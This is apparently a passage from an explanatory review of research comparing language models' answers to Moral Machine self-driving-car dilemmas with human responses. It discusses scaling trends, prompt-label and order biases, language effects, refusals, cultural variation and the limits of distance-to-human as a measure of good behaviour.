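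Newer versions were not reliably closer to human choices. For the Llama model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the distance doubled from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1. Two early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash spared pedestrians over passengers about 15% of the time, and the next version did so about 85% of the time.

Size was a better guide. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. Most judged 10,000 scenarios, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. The distance D fell with size S according to

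D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance by 21% (a factor of 10^(−0.10)), and halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. One of the fitted lines falls from about 1.4 at a billion parameters to 0.7 at a trillion, and crosses 1.1, the coin's distance, at around ten billion. Size accounts for only half of the variation, so individual models scatter widely.

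Extended reasoning also brought models' choices closer to people's, especially for small models. After Takemoto controlled for model size, release date made no detectable difference. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, which is a short period for detecting a trend, and the sizes of the commercial models are estimates by outsiders. None of the studies discussed here covers models released in 2026.

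### Labels, languages and refusals

However close a model's AMCEs are to people's, they mean little if they depend on how the researcher words the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's test of Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" but kept the same scenarios, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

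Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's program didn't distribute the groups evenly between the two labels. Suppose Case 2 spares the younger group in 60% of the age scenarios. A model that always answers "Case 2" will then spare the young 60% of the time and the old 40%, for an AMCE of 0.2, even though age has no effect on its answers. When they balanced the scenarios, they found that some models chose roughly at random on several attributes.

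The two larger studies kept Takemoto's original prompts. Takemoto expects other prompts to change the numbers but not the trend with model size. That may be right, but if labels influence small models more than large ones, they could account for part of the trend.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, dealt with order effects by presenting every dilemma in both orders. They machine-translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and tested 19 models. Instead of AMCEs, they used six percentages, such as how often a model spares the young, and measured the distance between each model's percentages and people's on a scale from 0 to 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 and 3.1 series, had a distance below 0.6.

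Choosing at random would score well on this measure too. If the human percentages are those that the AMCEs imply (80% for an AMCE of 0.6, for example), random choices would be at a distance of about 0.5 from them. A model that always picked the first option would get the same score, because reversing the order of the options brings each of its percentages to exactly 50%. The closest model, the largest Llama 3.1, did more than choose at random or by position, since in most languages it always spared humans over animals.

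Language also affected the results. The same Llama model had a distance of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, though for most models the distance had little relation to how many people speak a language. Jin and colleagues also gave two Llama 3 models each dilemma in five wordings, in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed for 76% of the dilemmas, compared with the 37.5% expected from coin tosses, but rewording a dilemma could still change the answer.

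Many models refuse to answer such questions. Takemoto's Llama 2 gave a valid answer to about 80% of the scenarios, while a version nearly twice as large answered almost none, so Takemoto left it out. Jin and colleagues wrote the beginning of each answer, up to "it should save...", and let the model complete the sentence. They report that models give definite answers about species and numbers but avoid topics such as gender. An analysis that drops refusals therefore estimates a model's preference between men and women only from the cases where it did answer. A refusal may also be the closest a model can come to saying that sex shouldn't count, an answer that the website didn't offer people either.

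### An average that may describe nobody

Even a model with stable answers would be aiming at an odd target, because an AMCE mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly it affects their choices. Suppose 40% of respondents always spare an executive over a homeless person. The other 60% lean the other way, but only mildly, and spare the homeless person 60% of the time. The executive then survives in

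0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 40% = 64%

of the dilemmas, and the AMCE for status is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A model with the same AMCE would match this population perfectly, although most of its members lean towards the homeless person.

A global average can also fall between countries and match none of them, as can happen when a group is split into two camps. Takemoto acknowledges that the human values come mainly from Western countries and that a comparison with another culture's values might give different results.

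*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) compared language models with people in individual countries. Instead of a crash, the dilemmas involved a robot deciding whom to help first. The choices included three dementia patients or one, a child or a grandparent, and a chief executive or a homeless patient. Four models made 57,600 of these decisions, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico.

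Each country has a score for each preference, from 0 for the weakest AMCE among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. For sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0, although Japanese respondents also favoured the larger group. These scores aren't choice probabilities, so Ng and Kasneci checked only whether a model favours the larger group more often in the country whose people favour it more strongly. Across 864 comparisons between pairs of countries, the models got the order right only about 74 more times than they got it wrong, and many comparisons were ties. Mistral Large did clearly better than the other three models. Giving the models examples of local attitudes improved the results, while asking them to reason step by step sometimes made the results worse.

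The prompt always listed the larger, younger or higher-status group first. To check whether this mattered, Ng and Kasneci subtracted the same amount from every result, but that doesn't change the order of the countries. A tendency to pick the first option could still have distorted the comparison if it was stronger in some languages than in others. People's views about fatal crashes may also be a poor guide to who should get a therapy session first, so Ng and Kasneci rely on the order of the countries, not the size of the preferences.

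### Predicting people, resembling them and behaving well

A small distance between a model's choices and people's could mean that the model can predict what people choose, that it has dispositions like theirs, or that it behaves well. Each claim needs different evidence.

The distance doesn't test prediction, because the model makes its own choices rather than estimating what people would choose. A model could spare the young in 75% of age dilemmas, as respondents did, and yet spare the old in the dilemmas where respondents most favoured the young. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests prediction directly by asking language models to estimate how a group's answers would divide, using questions from 20 datasets that include the Moral Machine. A perfect estimate scores 100, and assuming that every answer is equally common scores 0. For example, if 75% of people spare the young,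 an estimate of 65% is wrong by 10 points, while an even split is wrong by 25, so the estimate scores about 60.

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 over all the datasets, and ten models scored below zero. The leading models did worse on moral dilemmas and gambles than on opinion surveys. Extra reasoning did not meaningfully improve scores, although in Takemoto's study it was associated with smaller distances between models and people. The two studies tested different models, but the contrast suggests that predicting people and choosing like them are separate abilities. Tests that ask language models to predict people thus show that they can do so to a modest degree.

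A shared disposition should persist when the labels change and carry over to related choices. The preferences for humans and for larger groups are the strongest candidates, because they appear in most large models from several companies. Other preferences, such as Gemini's between passengers and pedestrians, reversed with an update.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) studied how training in one setting carries over to another. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other to give equal weight to its own payoff and the payoff it would get if both players acted as it did. Lu and colleagues then asked both versions and the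 original model questions about self-driving cars from a 2016 survey. These questions are simpler than the website's scenarios and yield no AMCEs.

A language model that gives the majority's answer to a dilemma may still not match the attitudes that go with it. All three models always judged that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, as 74% to 79% of people did. When people imagined a family member on board, they rated their willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers at 46 out of 100, and a car that saves the most lives at about 27. All three models rated the life-saving car higher. Training did affect the ratings. The self-interested version's rating of the life-saving car fell from 87.5 with a coworker on board to 20 with a relative, while the other version's hardly changed.

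As a measure of good behaviour, the distance is misleading. Suppose a model ignored age, sex, fitness and status, as German law requires of driverless cars in unavoidable crashes, and matched people exactly on the other five attributes. Its distance would be

√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.62,

about the same as the best GPT-4 version's. To get any closer to people, it would have to start distinguishing between them by personal characteristics. GPT-4 also loses points for sparing humans over pets more consistently than visitors did, which few people would call a fault. Takemoto himself warns that the models' strong preference for women conflicts with the German ethics commission's guidelines, although it points in the same direction as the human average.

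Oh and Demberg also used scenarios in which no values conflict, so one answer is clearly right. The model they tested was highly accurate on them, however they worded the prompt. Such scenarios don't test how a model handles hard cases, but they can reveal a fault in it without treating the preferences of Moral Machine visitors as the standard.
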